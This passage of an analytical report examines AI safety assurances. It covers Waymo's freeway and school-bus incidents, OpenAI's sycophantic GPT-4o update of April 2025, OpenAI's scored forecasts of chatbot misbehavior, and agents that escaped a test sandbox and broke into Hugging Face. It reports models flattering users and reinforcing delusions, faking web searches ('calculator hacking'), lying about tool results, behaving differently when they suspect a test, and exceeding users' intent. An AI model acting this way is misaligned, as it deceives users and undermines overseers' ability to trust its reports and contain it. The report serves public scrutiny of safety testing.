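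When Waymo returned to freeways in June, it in effect gave a conditional assurance that its cars were safe there with the new software and operational changes. The autumn incidents count against that assurance, because the cars entered closed lanes even with those safeguards in place. They also count against a broader claim that Waymo makes before it releases software. It prepares a safety case, a structured argument that the system poses no "unreasonable risk." That is close to an absolute assurance, and California's regulator reached the opposite conclusion about freeways. The collision after an officer's hand signals also bears on the broader claim, though one collision is weak evidence of unreasonable risk.

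### Why the average hardly moves

None of these failures contradicts the claim of 82% fewer injury crashes. A car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone doesn't add to Waymo's injury count. If one of those cars had injured a child, the count would have risen from 183 to 184, and the reduction would still have rounded to 82%. A fatal crash in a closed freeway lane would not have changed the 82% figure, because that figure covers only surface streets.

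The average also changes slowly after a software release, because it covers all of Waymo's driverless miles since the service began. If a faulty release doubled the rate of injury crashes for 20 million miles, which the current fleet drives in several weeks, it would cause about 13 extra injury crashes and reduce the published reduction from 82% to 81%. Waymo combines releases because smaller samples would give less certain results, and it relies on its safety case to approve each new release. The release that caused its cars to drive past school buses also went through that approval process.

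## The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, that made it praise users excessively and agree with them too readily, a fault that AI researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It can replace the model behind ChatGPT in about a day, whereas Waymo took eight weeks to update its cars after they began driving past stopped school buses.

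In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained how it had tested the update and why it had released it despite some testers' doubts. A New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The two accounts mostly agree but differ on how clearly the testers had identified the problem.

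### What OpenAI announced and what users saw

OpenAI began releasing the update on April 24 and finished the next day. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced that it had "improved both intelligence and personality." Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025) noted that the company shared no benchmark scores because the improvements were hard to quantify, and quoted an employee who found the model "super engaging." OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* described "subtle changes" that would make the model more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes.

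Altman claimed the new version was better without saying in what respect. By one measure he was right, since users in OpenAI's tests had preferred it. But after its release, many users immediately complained about unearned flattery. When someone mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe," ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential." More seriously, according to OpenAI's review, the model also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger, urged them to act impulsively and reinforced negative emotions. Steven Adler, who once led OpenAI's product safety team, wrote in DT Next's *Moral hazard* that the model had reinforced extreme delusions, such as a belief that the FBI was after the user.

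By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had decided the model's behavior was unacceptable. Late that night it tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The restored version, from late March, was also sycophantic, though less so. OpenAI called its responses "more balanced," but Altman acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and the March update was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep the March version's gains in math, science and coding. "More balanced" was probably true compared with the April model, but it gave users little idea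 of how much flattery remained.

### How OpenAI tested its updates

OpenAI's engineers updated GPT-4o by training an existing model further. They tried many small changes separately, combined the promising ones, and then ran several checks on the combined model.

OpenAI started with offline evaluations, which are tests on fixed sets of prompts or tasks. These covered areas such as math, coding, personality, and general usefulness. Experienced staff also spent a lot of time talking to the model, which the company informally called "vibe checks." They judged whether its replies felt helpful and respectful, and whether it followed the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave.

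Safety evaluations came next. A bad result could block a release, but these tests mostly covered harm by malicious users and high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI also measured some other misbehavior, including deception, but mainly to track progress. It ran further tests on models that might have dangerous new abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks.

Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test with a small number of users. It measured how often they clicked thumbs up or thumbs down, which version they preferred side by side, and how much they used each one. For the April update, engineers had made many candidate versions and narrowed them to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. A version that staff called HH clearly won the A/B tests. Users liked its responses more and were more likely to return to it daily, according to four employees.

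### How a second reward can favor flattery

OpenAI trains its chatbots partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to a prompt, each response gets a score, and training makes the higher-scoring responses more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether the answer is correct and whether users like it.

The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check." A thumbs down often identifies a real mistake, so the data are useful, but people also click thumbs up because an answer pleases them.

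Suppose someone asks ChatGPT about a bad business plan. An honest answer scores 0.80 on the main signal and 0.50 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering answer scores 0.60 and 0.90. These numbers are invented, and the combined score is a weighted average of the two signals.

| Weight on thumbs signal | Honest answer | Flattering answer | Answer that training favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 | Honest |
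| 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 | Honest |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 | Flattering |

If w is the weight on the thumbs signal, the honest answer scores 0.80 − 0.30w and the flattering one 0.60 + 0.30w. The two are equal when w is one third. Below that, the thumbs signal narrows the gap, but the honest answer still scores higher. Above it, training starts to push the model toward flattery, although neither answer has changed and the main signal still gives the honest one a higher score.

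The example also helps explain how OpenAI could test each change separately and miss the problem. If two changes each moved 20 percentage points of weight to users' approval, either one alone would leave the honest answer ahead, but together they would put it behind. The other changes in the real update included better use of memory and fresher data, which would not have shifted the weights as directly. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence of a broad effect.

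### The evidence when OpenAI decided

The offline evaluations, including those on behavior, generally looked good, and so did the A/B tests. OpenAI's only contrary evidence was its expert testers' impressions. According to the company's review, some testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but some were more concerned about changes in its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing.

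Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries about a clearer warning. The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if staff discussed the problem there without reporting it as a formal test result. The difference matters because managers can easily discount a vague sense that something is wrong, but they can test for a specific fault.

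OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so the model's good scores on offline evaluations were not evidence that it was free of the problem. Staff had discussed the risk for some time, and the Model Spec discouraged sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but had not yet added tests for them to the release process. Anthropic, a rival company, had developed a sycophancy test in 2022. Adler estimated that OpenAI could have checked for sycophancy with less than $10 of computing power.

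The A/B tests were weaker evidence than they seemed. OpenAI had trained the model on users' approval, chosen among several candidates partly by that approval, and then cited it as the reason for the release. A model that had learned to flatter people would do well at each stage. Facebook had a similar problem when it used comments to measure what was good for people. A/B tests are also bad at revealing a fault that the old and new versions share, and the March version was already too flattering.

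The A/B tests could also easily miss harm to a small group. OpenAI later estimated that about 0.07% of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. An A/B test with 10,000 users would include about seven such people. If the chatbot encouraged their delusions and they came back for hours every day, the test would record more use, which OpenAI treated as a good sign.

OpenAI said it released the update because of positive signals from users who had tried it. That is understandable, since the product is for users, not testers. But the company's process also made the choice likely. No rule allowed concerns about personality to block a release, and the testers had no numbers to compare with the A/B results. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, who oversaw the update, had also come to treat the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT as an important measure of success.

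### Should OpenAI have followed its testers?

Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, wrote that OpenAI's biggest miss was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests outweigh testers' "vibe checks". The testers were right about this update, but that doesn't show companies should always follow testers' impressions. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in a year, and it has not said how often testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out well.

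Suppose 10 of every 100 updates have a serious behavioral fault, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones. If they objected whenever they felt uneasy, they would object to 8 faulty updates and 18 sound ones, so 69% of their objections would be false alarms. Testers may also dislike things that users reasonably want. When OpenAI later released a less flattering model, some users called it cold and felt they had lost a friend.

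A false alarm does little harm if it only delays a release for a few days while staff investigate. The obvious way to investigate the testers' objection to HH was to give the old and new models a set of bad plans and mistaken beliefs and count how often each one agreed. So a better rule would be to let testers' doubts stop a release until somebody has tested the specific concern. OpenAI could have followed this rule in April without deciding whether impressions are generally more reliable than A/B tests.

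### What OpenAI changed

In its review, OpenAI promised to treat issues such as deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible grounds for blocking a release, and to act on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals" even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and explain even small updates, including their known limitations. It later made numerical forecasts of how often new models would misbehave.

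In early June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a new version of another model, o4-mini, less than a week after releasing it. Automated monitoring had detected an increase in flagged content. This is good evidence that the company was watching its models after release and was willing to reverse a mistake, but its pre-release checks had again missed the problem.

GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back more against delusions. That October, Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for children and families, worked with psychiatrists at Stanford University to compare the two models. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab involved, said GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave more specific advice, but failed to notice harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. A lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology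 also found that GPT-5 did significantly better in simulated crises, but still responded poorly to people who felt addicted to chatbots.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports test scores from before and after the October 3 update to GPT-5. The share of acceptable responses rose from 27% to 93% on a test of conversations with possible signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, and from 51% to 98% on a test of emotional reliance. Staff had built both tests around cases that existing models handled badly, so the August version of GPT-5 was bound to score low, and neither score measures performance in ordinary use. The tests measure how a model responds to vulnerable people, which is related to sycophancy but distinct from it.

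OpenAI had neither test when it released the August model, and ran them on it later. The company released this new default model without a standard test of whether it encouraged delusions, more than three months after promising to take behavior as seriously as other safety risks.

### Altman's assurance of October 2025

On September 2, 2025, OpenAI announced a 120-day program of protections for teenagers and people in crisis. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that the company had begun sending some sensitive conversations to models that followed its safety guidelines more consistently, and that more than 90 physicians would advise it.

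Six weeks later, Altman said OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could now "safely relax the restrictions in most cases," according to Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025). He also planned to allow erotica for verified adults. Keegan reports in *Sam Altman says OpenAI fixed ChatGPT's serious mental health issues* that the company wanted ChatGPT to behave more in the ways people had liked in GPT-4o.

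Altman gave no figures, but OpenAI published some on October 27 in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The numbers of people in the table assume 800 million weekly users, and some people may belong to more than one group.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people | Fewer poor responses than August's GPT-5, in actual use | Fewer poor responses than GPT-4o, as rated by clinicians |
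|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 65% | 39% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 65% | 52% |
| Possible unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 80% | 42% |

The first two columns of figures do not show how many people ChatGPT harmed, because any group of 800 million people includes many with psychosis or suicidal thoughts. The estimates are also uncertain, as OpenAI acknowledged. If its software wrongly flagged just 0.1% of users, the false alarms alone would exceed the whole estimate for psychosis and mania.

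The improvements are better evidence for Altman's claim, and "mitigate" can mean "reduce." Clinicians found smaller improvements than OpenAI measured in actual use, but they compared GPT-5 with a different model on deliberately difficult conversations. They agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of ratings. OpenAI also did not publish the rate of poor responses in actual use, so outsiders can't tell how many remained. For example, if the August model had responded badly to 10% of the 1.2 million people who showed signs of suicidal planning each week, a 65% reduction would still leave 42,000 people a week receiving bad responses.

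The evidence for "safely relax" was much weaker. The October figures covered the model people were already using, which OpenAI had just made more careful. Altman cited the improvement to justify making ChatGPT less restricted and more like GPT-4o. Those changes could undo some of the improvement, so the figures could not show that a friendlier model would be safe, and OpenAI needed to test the model again after making them.

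OpenAI also had a commercial reason to relax the restrictions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Turley told staff in October that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure ever and that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

### Objections from former staff

Adler argued that OpenAI should prove its claim before bringing back erotica. He criticized the company for leaving out historical comparisons that would show whether things had improved, and called for regular public reports, perhaps every three months. His criticism is too broad, because OpenAI had compared the new model's responses with those of older models. But it had not published earlier figures for how many users showed signs of psychosis or suicidal thinking, so its single estimate could not show a trend.

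Gretchen Krueger, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, said that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." In 2020, after people had become emotionally attached to chatbots built on OpenAI's technology, Krueger tested how the technology handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance.

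In March 2025, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received many strange emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into them, but the company's investigators were focused on problems such as fraud and foreign influence and were not yet searching conversations for signs of distress. An earlier study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, although this may be because lonely or distressed people use chatbots more.

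### The lawsuits

The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalized and three who died. Some families and users have sued, alleging that ChatGPT was unreasonably dangerous, reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports that a San Francisco judge ordered 13 cases to proceed together, while National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) gives the number as 12. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the plaintiffs, announced three more suits that it expected to join the coordinated cases.

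One of the coordinated cases concerns Adam Raine, a California teenager who began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and died in April. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the chatbot periodically suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family. After his parents sued that August, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. The conversations began before the April 25 update, so the suit bears on GPT-4o more generally. They also predate Altman's October assurance, so they cannot show whether it was true. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

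Eight states sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, accusing it of misleading people into thinking that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children and would keep improving them. The incidents may all date from before August 2026, when the company introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger safeguards. But in October, Common Sense Media, which had helped to find GPT-5 safer than GPT-4o a year earlier, said that some of the new safeguards did not work as intended. It urged OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until it could offer teenagers a safe product.

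## OpenAI's scored forecasts of chatbot misbehavior

In October 2025, Altman said that OpenAI had mitigated ChatGPT's serious mental health problems, but he gave no figures. Five months later, the company published numerical estimates of how often a new model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, would misbehave, and its researchers later compared such forecasts with what happened. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, called deployment simulation. The researchers published their misses and their successes, so outsiders can judge how well calibrated the forecasts were.

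### How deployment simulation works

As with GPT-5, OpenAI tested GPT-5.4 on deliberately difficult prompts, which do not measure behavior in ordinary use. For example, the model gave unacceptable answers to 21% of the harassment prompts, but only about 0.06% of its replies to real users contained harassment.

Deployment simulation uses ordinary conversations instead. The researchers start with recent conversations between users and the model already in service, and remove identifying details. They pick users' messages at random and cut each conversation off after the chosen message. The unreleased model then writes the next reply. For example, a user might have asked GPT-5.2 three questions about a lease. If the researchers pick the third, GPT-5.4 receives the first two questions with GPT-5.2's answers, and then answers the third itself.

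An automated audit searches the new replies for previously unseen kinds of misbehavior. The researchers add any it finds to their list and settle on grading instructions for each item. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, then grades every new reply. If it flags 20 of 100,000 replies for harassment, the forecast is 20 per 100,000. The researchers freeze that number before they look at the outcome. After the release, the same grader applies the same instructions to a random sample of the new model's real conversations.

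Using the same grader for both steps makes the comparison fair, but the grader can still be wrong. If it missed half of all harassment both times, the forecast could match the measured rate exactly while the true rate was twice as high.

### What the researchers tested

The study covers the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The researchers analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, including 700,000 with GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior. Eleven concern harmful content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. In most of the other nine, the model misleads the user, for example by claiming to have finished work it has not done.

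The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered their first forecasts on March 6, 2026, around the time of the release. They then changed the simulation to make it more realistic, registered new forecasts on April 20 and looked at the outcomes the next day. Nobody on the team had seen the outcomes before then, so they could not have adjusted the new forecasts to fit them. But the model had already been public for more than six weeks, so the April forecasts could not have informed the decision to release it.

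### The error measure and the largest miss

To measure how far a forecast rate r₁ was from an observed rate r₂, the researchers divided the larger by the smaller:

error = max(r₁/r₂, r₂/r₁)

If the observed rate is 10 per 100,000, forecasts of 5 and 20 are both off by a factor of 2. The formula fails when the grader finds no cases, because one of the rates is then zero. The researchers therefore calculated each rate as (K + ½)/(N + 1), where K is the number of cases and N the number of replies. Zero cases in 200,000 replies would count as a rate of 0.25 per 100,000.

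OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), which announced the research, reports a median error of 1.5. The table shows seven of the 20 April forecasts for GPT-5.4, with all rates per 100,000 replies. The last column gives the error from assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2.

| Behavior | GPT-5.2's rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed for GPT-5.4 | Error of the forecast | Error of "no change" |
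|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about what its tools did | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
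| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

Some of these forecasts were very accurate. For example, the simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools three times as often as GPT-5.2. But the nine largest errors among the 20 forecasts were all underestimates, which are more dangerous than overestimates in a safety forecast.

The largest was for calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. In calculator hacking, the model uses ChatGPT's web search tool to do arithmetic but behaves as though it had searched. For example, when a user asks for the latest figure on a topic, the model might do a pointless sum instead of searching, then answer from memory. The user would then trust the answer more than they should. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, in which a model scores well in training without doing what its trainers wanted.

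The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. The forecast also implied a large fall from GPT-5.2's rate, but the rate more than tripled.

### Comparison with simpler forecasts

OpenAI's most favorable result was in predicting whether a behavior would become more or less common. Where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 92% of cases, compared with 54% for the difficult-prompt tests, which OpenAI already used in release decisions.

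Those percentages mean that the simulation was right in 12 of 13 cases and the difficult prompts in 7. All 13 cases involved harmful content, and nine were retrospective. Three of the five cases that make up the difference concern extremist content. No model had failed any of the difficult prompts in that category, so that test predicted no change, which the researchers counted as wrong. Without those three cases, the simulation would have been right in 9 of 10 and the difficult prompts in 7. When the researchers included smaller changes, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16. The simulation was probably better, but by less than the percentages suggest.

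Williams and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, between forecast and observed rates across 60 pairs, 20 for each of three models. A high correlation is easy to get here because some kinds of misbehavior are always far more common than others. GPT-5.4 presented made-up facts as true about 70 times as often as it produced extremist content, and any sensible forecast would reflect such a gap. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for "no change." The median error was about 1.5 for both.

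The researchers had planned a formal test of whether the simulation would beat "no change." They scored each forecast p by how surprising it made the observed count of K cases in N replies:

score = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

The simulation had the lower (better) score for 11 of 20 behaviors, but its average score was slightly worse. The p-value was 0.66, meaning that if the two methods were equally good, chance alone would produce a result at least this favorable to the simulation about two-thirds of the time. So the test did not support the claim that the simulation was better overall.

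This score gives more weight to common behaviors. The simulation's forecasts of made-up facts hurt its score more than its forecasts of calculator hacking did, even though its error on made-up facts was only 2.5. Its forecasts of lying about tools helped its score the most.

The simulation beat a forecast of "no change" for 8 of the 11 behaviors whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 whose rates had changed less. OpenAI argued that large changes are the most important ones to forecast. That is reasonable, but nobody knows in advance which rates will change that much. Choosing those cases afterwards selects on the outcome and guarantees that the "no change" forecast is off by a factor of at least 1.5 in each one.

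The statistical test results also depended on the version of the forecasts. In this table, a smaller p-value is stronger evidence that the simulation was better, and researchers conventionally look for a value below 0.05.

| Version | p-value against "no change" | p-value against difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| First forecasts, March 6 | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Revised forecasts, April 20 | 0.20 | 0.006 |
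| After corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found two mistakes that had favored their method. One had made the difficult-prompt estimates less accurate. The other was a copying error that put GPT-5.2's rate of made-up facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made a forecast of "no change" look bad. They corrected both and warned readers not to treat the final 0.047 as confirmation. Someone without access to OpenAI's data would have been unlikely to find either mistake.

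Most of this did not reach the public. In the text of its announcement, OpenAI called the GPT-5.4 forecasts "pre-registered" and compared them with a forecast of "no change" only for the behaviors that had changed most. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* repeated the 92% and 54% figures but did not mention the failed test.

### What OpenAI said when it released GPT-5.4

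OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) cited early forecasts as an additional signal that the release was "unlikely to produce very significant increases" in misbehavior, especially of the most concerning kinds. It did not define "very significant." If doubling counts, the assurance failed for five of the 20 behaviors, including lying about tools and encouraging emotional reliance. But all five remained rare, and the most common occurred in about 0.2% of replies.

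OpenAI also estimated that GPT-5.4 would violate the company's harassment policy in 46.6 of every 100,000 replies. It expected the real rate to be lower because ChatGPT has safeguards beyond the model's training. The researchers later observed 63.4 violations per 100,000 replies, but it is unclear whether they counted replies that those safeguards blocked.

In the same document, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 did better than earlier models in long simulated conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. In real use, the rate of replies encouraging emotional reliance rose from 12.6 to 32.1 per 100,000, although the test score, taken as a forecast, would have suggested a fall. Both results can be true because the simulated users were trying to provoke bad answers, and the mix of real conversations may have changed between the two models.

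### Where the errors came from

The researchers separated error caused by the simulation from error caused by the change in conversations. To measure the first, they had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own real conversations. A perfect simulation would reproduce the real rates of misbehavior, so any difference had to come from the simulation. To measure the second, they compared this run with one based on GPT-5.2's conversations.

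Most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came mainly from the simulation. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with a different system from the one that serves ChatGPT's users. They say they have fixed this. Web searches are also hard to reproduce because their results keep changing.

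For a typical misbehavior, a single model's rate varied more from week to week than the rate varied from one model to the next. OpenAI sometimes changes a model's standing instructions after release, which may explain part of this weekly variation. If so, a forecast made at release can go out of date even if the model isn't replaced.

By late April, OpenAI was more cautious about the method. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) called the forecasts "still experimental" and acknowledged that they sometimes had "significant biases." OpenAI kept improving the simulation, and in July its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) said the method had changed too much to score the GPT-5.5 forecasts fairly.

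### Whether models recognize the simulation as a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is a problem for any test of behavior because a model may behave better when it expects to be graded. OpenAI has reported that it has already affected some test results. A simulation based on real conversations should contain fewer clues that it is a test.

The researchers collected GPT-5.2's responses in real conversations, simulated ones and traditional tests, which included math problems, coding tasks and situations designed to tempt a model to cheat. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 then judged whether each record came from a test. It classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of records from each kind of traditional test. Its reasoning relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. In most of the real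 conversations it misclassified, people were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

That experiment measures whether a model can recognize a test when asked to. The researchers also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning to see whether it thought about tests without being asked. GPT-5.2 mentioned that it might be in a test of its alignment, meaning whether it acts as its builder intends, in 0.018% of real conversations and in 1.2% to 26.8% of alignment tests. It reasoned about graders or oversight more generally in 0.12% of real conversations and in 62% to 76% of those tests. In the simulation, both rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in real conversations.

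These results strongly support using real conversations, but they come from an easy case, because GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations in which it had written the earlier replies. A new model has to continue an older model's conversations, and the earlier replies may be unlike its own.

Coding agents are harder to simulate. An agent may run hundreds of commands, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. The researchers therefore had another model invent the results of each command, using about 120,000 records of coding work by OpenAI employees. At first, a judge picked the simulated record as the real one only 11.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected for a perfect imitation. The figure rose to 49.5% when the simulating model also had the original record, a copy of the code, examples of past results and read-only access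 to some network services.

The gap in awareness was larger for a later model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for the previous model and 0.76% in the original records. The comparison is not exact because the original records came from a mixture of models. A forecast for Astra could be too optimistic if the model behaves better when it suspects a test. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model voiced this suspicion, Astra still took about 57% fewer serious misaligned actions than its predecessor.

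### A version that outsiders can run

Outside researchers cannot see ChatGPT's private conversations, so OpenAI also tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users got free access to older ChatGPT models in return for letting researchers publish their chats. OpenAI had each new model write the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations.

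Forecasts based on WildChat had an average error of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would behave better in 63.9% of comparisons, while guessing would be right in about half. Outsiders usually cannot read a model's full reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behavior from 2.5 to 3.1, but the difference was not statistically significant.

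*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) gives more detail, using a slightly different set of models. GPT-5.1 produced calculator hacking on WildChat at about the same rate as in real use, even though the original conversations predate that behavior. But the forecasts were imprecise overall, with 95% falling within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six behaviors most closely tied to agents' work, such as lying about tools. Two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, so the sample contains little of the long, tool-based work in which such behavior occurs.

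The public version lets outsiders make a forecast, but only OpenAI can check that forecast against real use. An independent group could still use the public version to question a builder's figures, especially for ordinary chat.

### What the forecasts leave out

The main forecasts exclude ChatGPT Enterprise, the API (through which other companies build on OpenAI's models), the coding agent Codex, conversations with attached files, and Temporary Chats, which people may well choose for sensitive subjects. They also exclude users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. A low forecast rate of harassment in ChatGPT is therefore weak evidence of the rate in a companion app that another company has built on the same model.

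The simulation can include a long conversation, but the new model writes only the next reply. If the model would gradually become more flattering or hostile over 50 replies, the simulation would not show the change, because an older model wrote the earlier replies. This gap is serious because Bing and GPT-4o had trouble in long conversations. The researchers tried simulating several replies in a row and found no meaningful improvement in their estimates, but those experiments were preliminary and measured average rates.

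Researchers also have to grade a behavior before they can forecast it. Flattery, the main fault in the April 2025 update, is not one of the 20 categories, although two cover encouraging delusions and emotional reliance. The automated audit is meant to catch behaviors the categories miss. The researchers predicted that no new kind of misaligned behavior would appear in more than about 0.003% of GPT-5.4's replies, and the audit found none.

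That threshold depends on the audit detecting any behavior that occurred at least ten times in 700,000 replies. A behavior with a true rate of 0.003% would occur about 20 times on average and very rarely fewer than ten. The rule of three would give a limit about seven times lower, but only if the audit detected every case. The main evidence that the audit works is that it would have found calculator hacking in GPT-5.1. The researchers ran that check afterwards, on a fairly common behavior they already knew about, and described the evidence as limited.

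OpenAI also does not expect the method to measure failures that happen less than once in 200,000 messages. Many ChatGPT users could still encounter a rarer failure, so if it could kill someone, a builder would need tests designed to provoke it.

A scored forecast is more useful than a general promise because customers can use its record to estimate how much room to leave for error. For 19 of GPT-5.4's 20 behaviors, the observed rate was no more than about 3.5 times the forecast, so a customer who sees a forecast of 10 per 100,000 might plan for 35. The exception, calculator hacking, occurred at six times the rate that margin would allow. All 20 forecasts also came from one simulation of one model, so they could share the same fault, and the next release may not match 19 out of 20.

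## OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

OpenAI's scored forecasts covered ordinary ChatGPT conversations but not the company's internal tests. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out long tasks with little supervision. The agents escaped their sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep them away from outside systems, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In the 15 days before the break-in, OpenAI had published two safety reports on one of the models involved.

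### What OpenAI said about GPT-5.6

OpenAI released GPT-5.6, a family of three models led by one called Sol, as a limited preview on June 26 and more widely on July 9. With each release it published a system card, the document in which an AI company reports its tests of a model. The *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) called the launch safeguards "our most robust yet," and the July card repeated the phrase. The launch announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), made almost the same claim.

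This assurance was comparative, and most of the evidence for it concerned misuse by customers. OpenAI had used more than 700,000 hours of computing on specialized chips to search for prompts that would defeat the safeguards. In July, OpenAI added that Sol's cybersecurity safeguards blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of previous models. That figure alone does not show how much harmful activity still got through, and OpenAI acknowledged that the stricter safeguards would also hinder harmless users.

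Both cards also warned that in coding work, Sol was more likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, to go beyond what the user intended, "though absolute rates remain low." OpenAI had simulated its staff's use of the model and graded misaligned actions, meaning those that go against the intentions of the people the model works for, from 0 to 4. Sol more often took level 3 actions, which a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. Monitoring of real use by staff showed a similar increase.

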